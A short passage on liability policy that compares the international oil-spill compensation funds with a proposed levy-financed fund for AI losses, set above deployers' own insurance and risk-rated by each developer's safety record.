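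A loss can also exceed what any defendant could pay. In shipping, when a tanker spills oil, the owner's compulsory insurance pays first, up to a limit. In countries that have joined the scheme, international funds then pay further claims, up to a total of 750 million special drawing rights (the International Monetary Fund's unit of account), or roughly $1 billion. Companies that receive oil by sea finance these funds, so the industry that benefits from the cargo shares the cost even though it doesn't run the ships.

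A similar fund for AI could be financed by a levy on developers and cover losses above the deployers' own insurance. It could pay victims quickly and then try to recover the money from whichever company was at fault. If developers earned $50 billion a year from business customers, a 1% levy would raise $5 billion in ten years, which would barely cover the cost of one bridge. The rate would need to vary with each developer's safety record, because a flat rate would charge careful and careless developers the same and weaken the incentive to take care.
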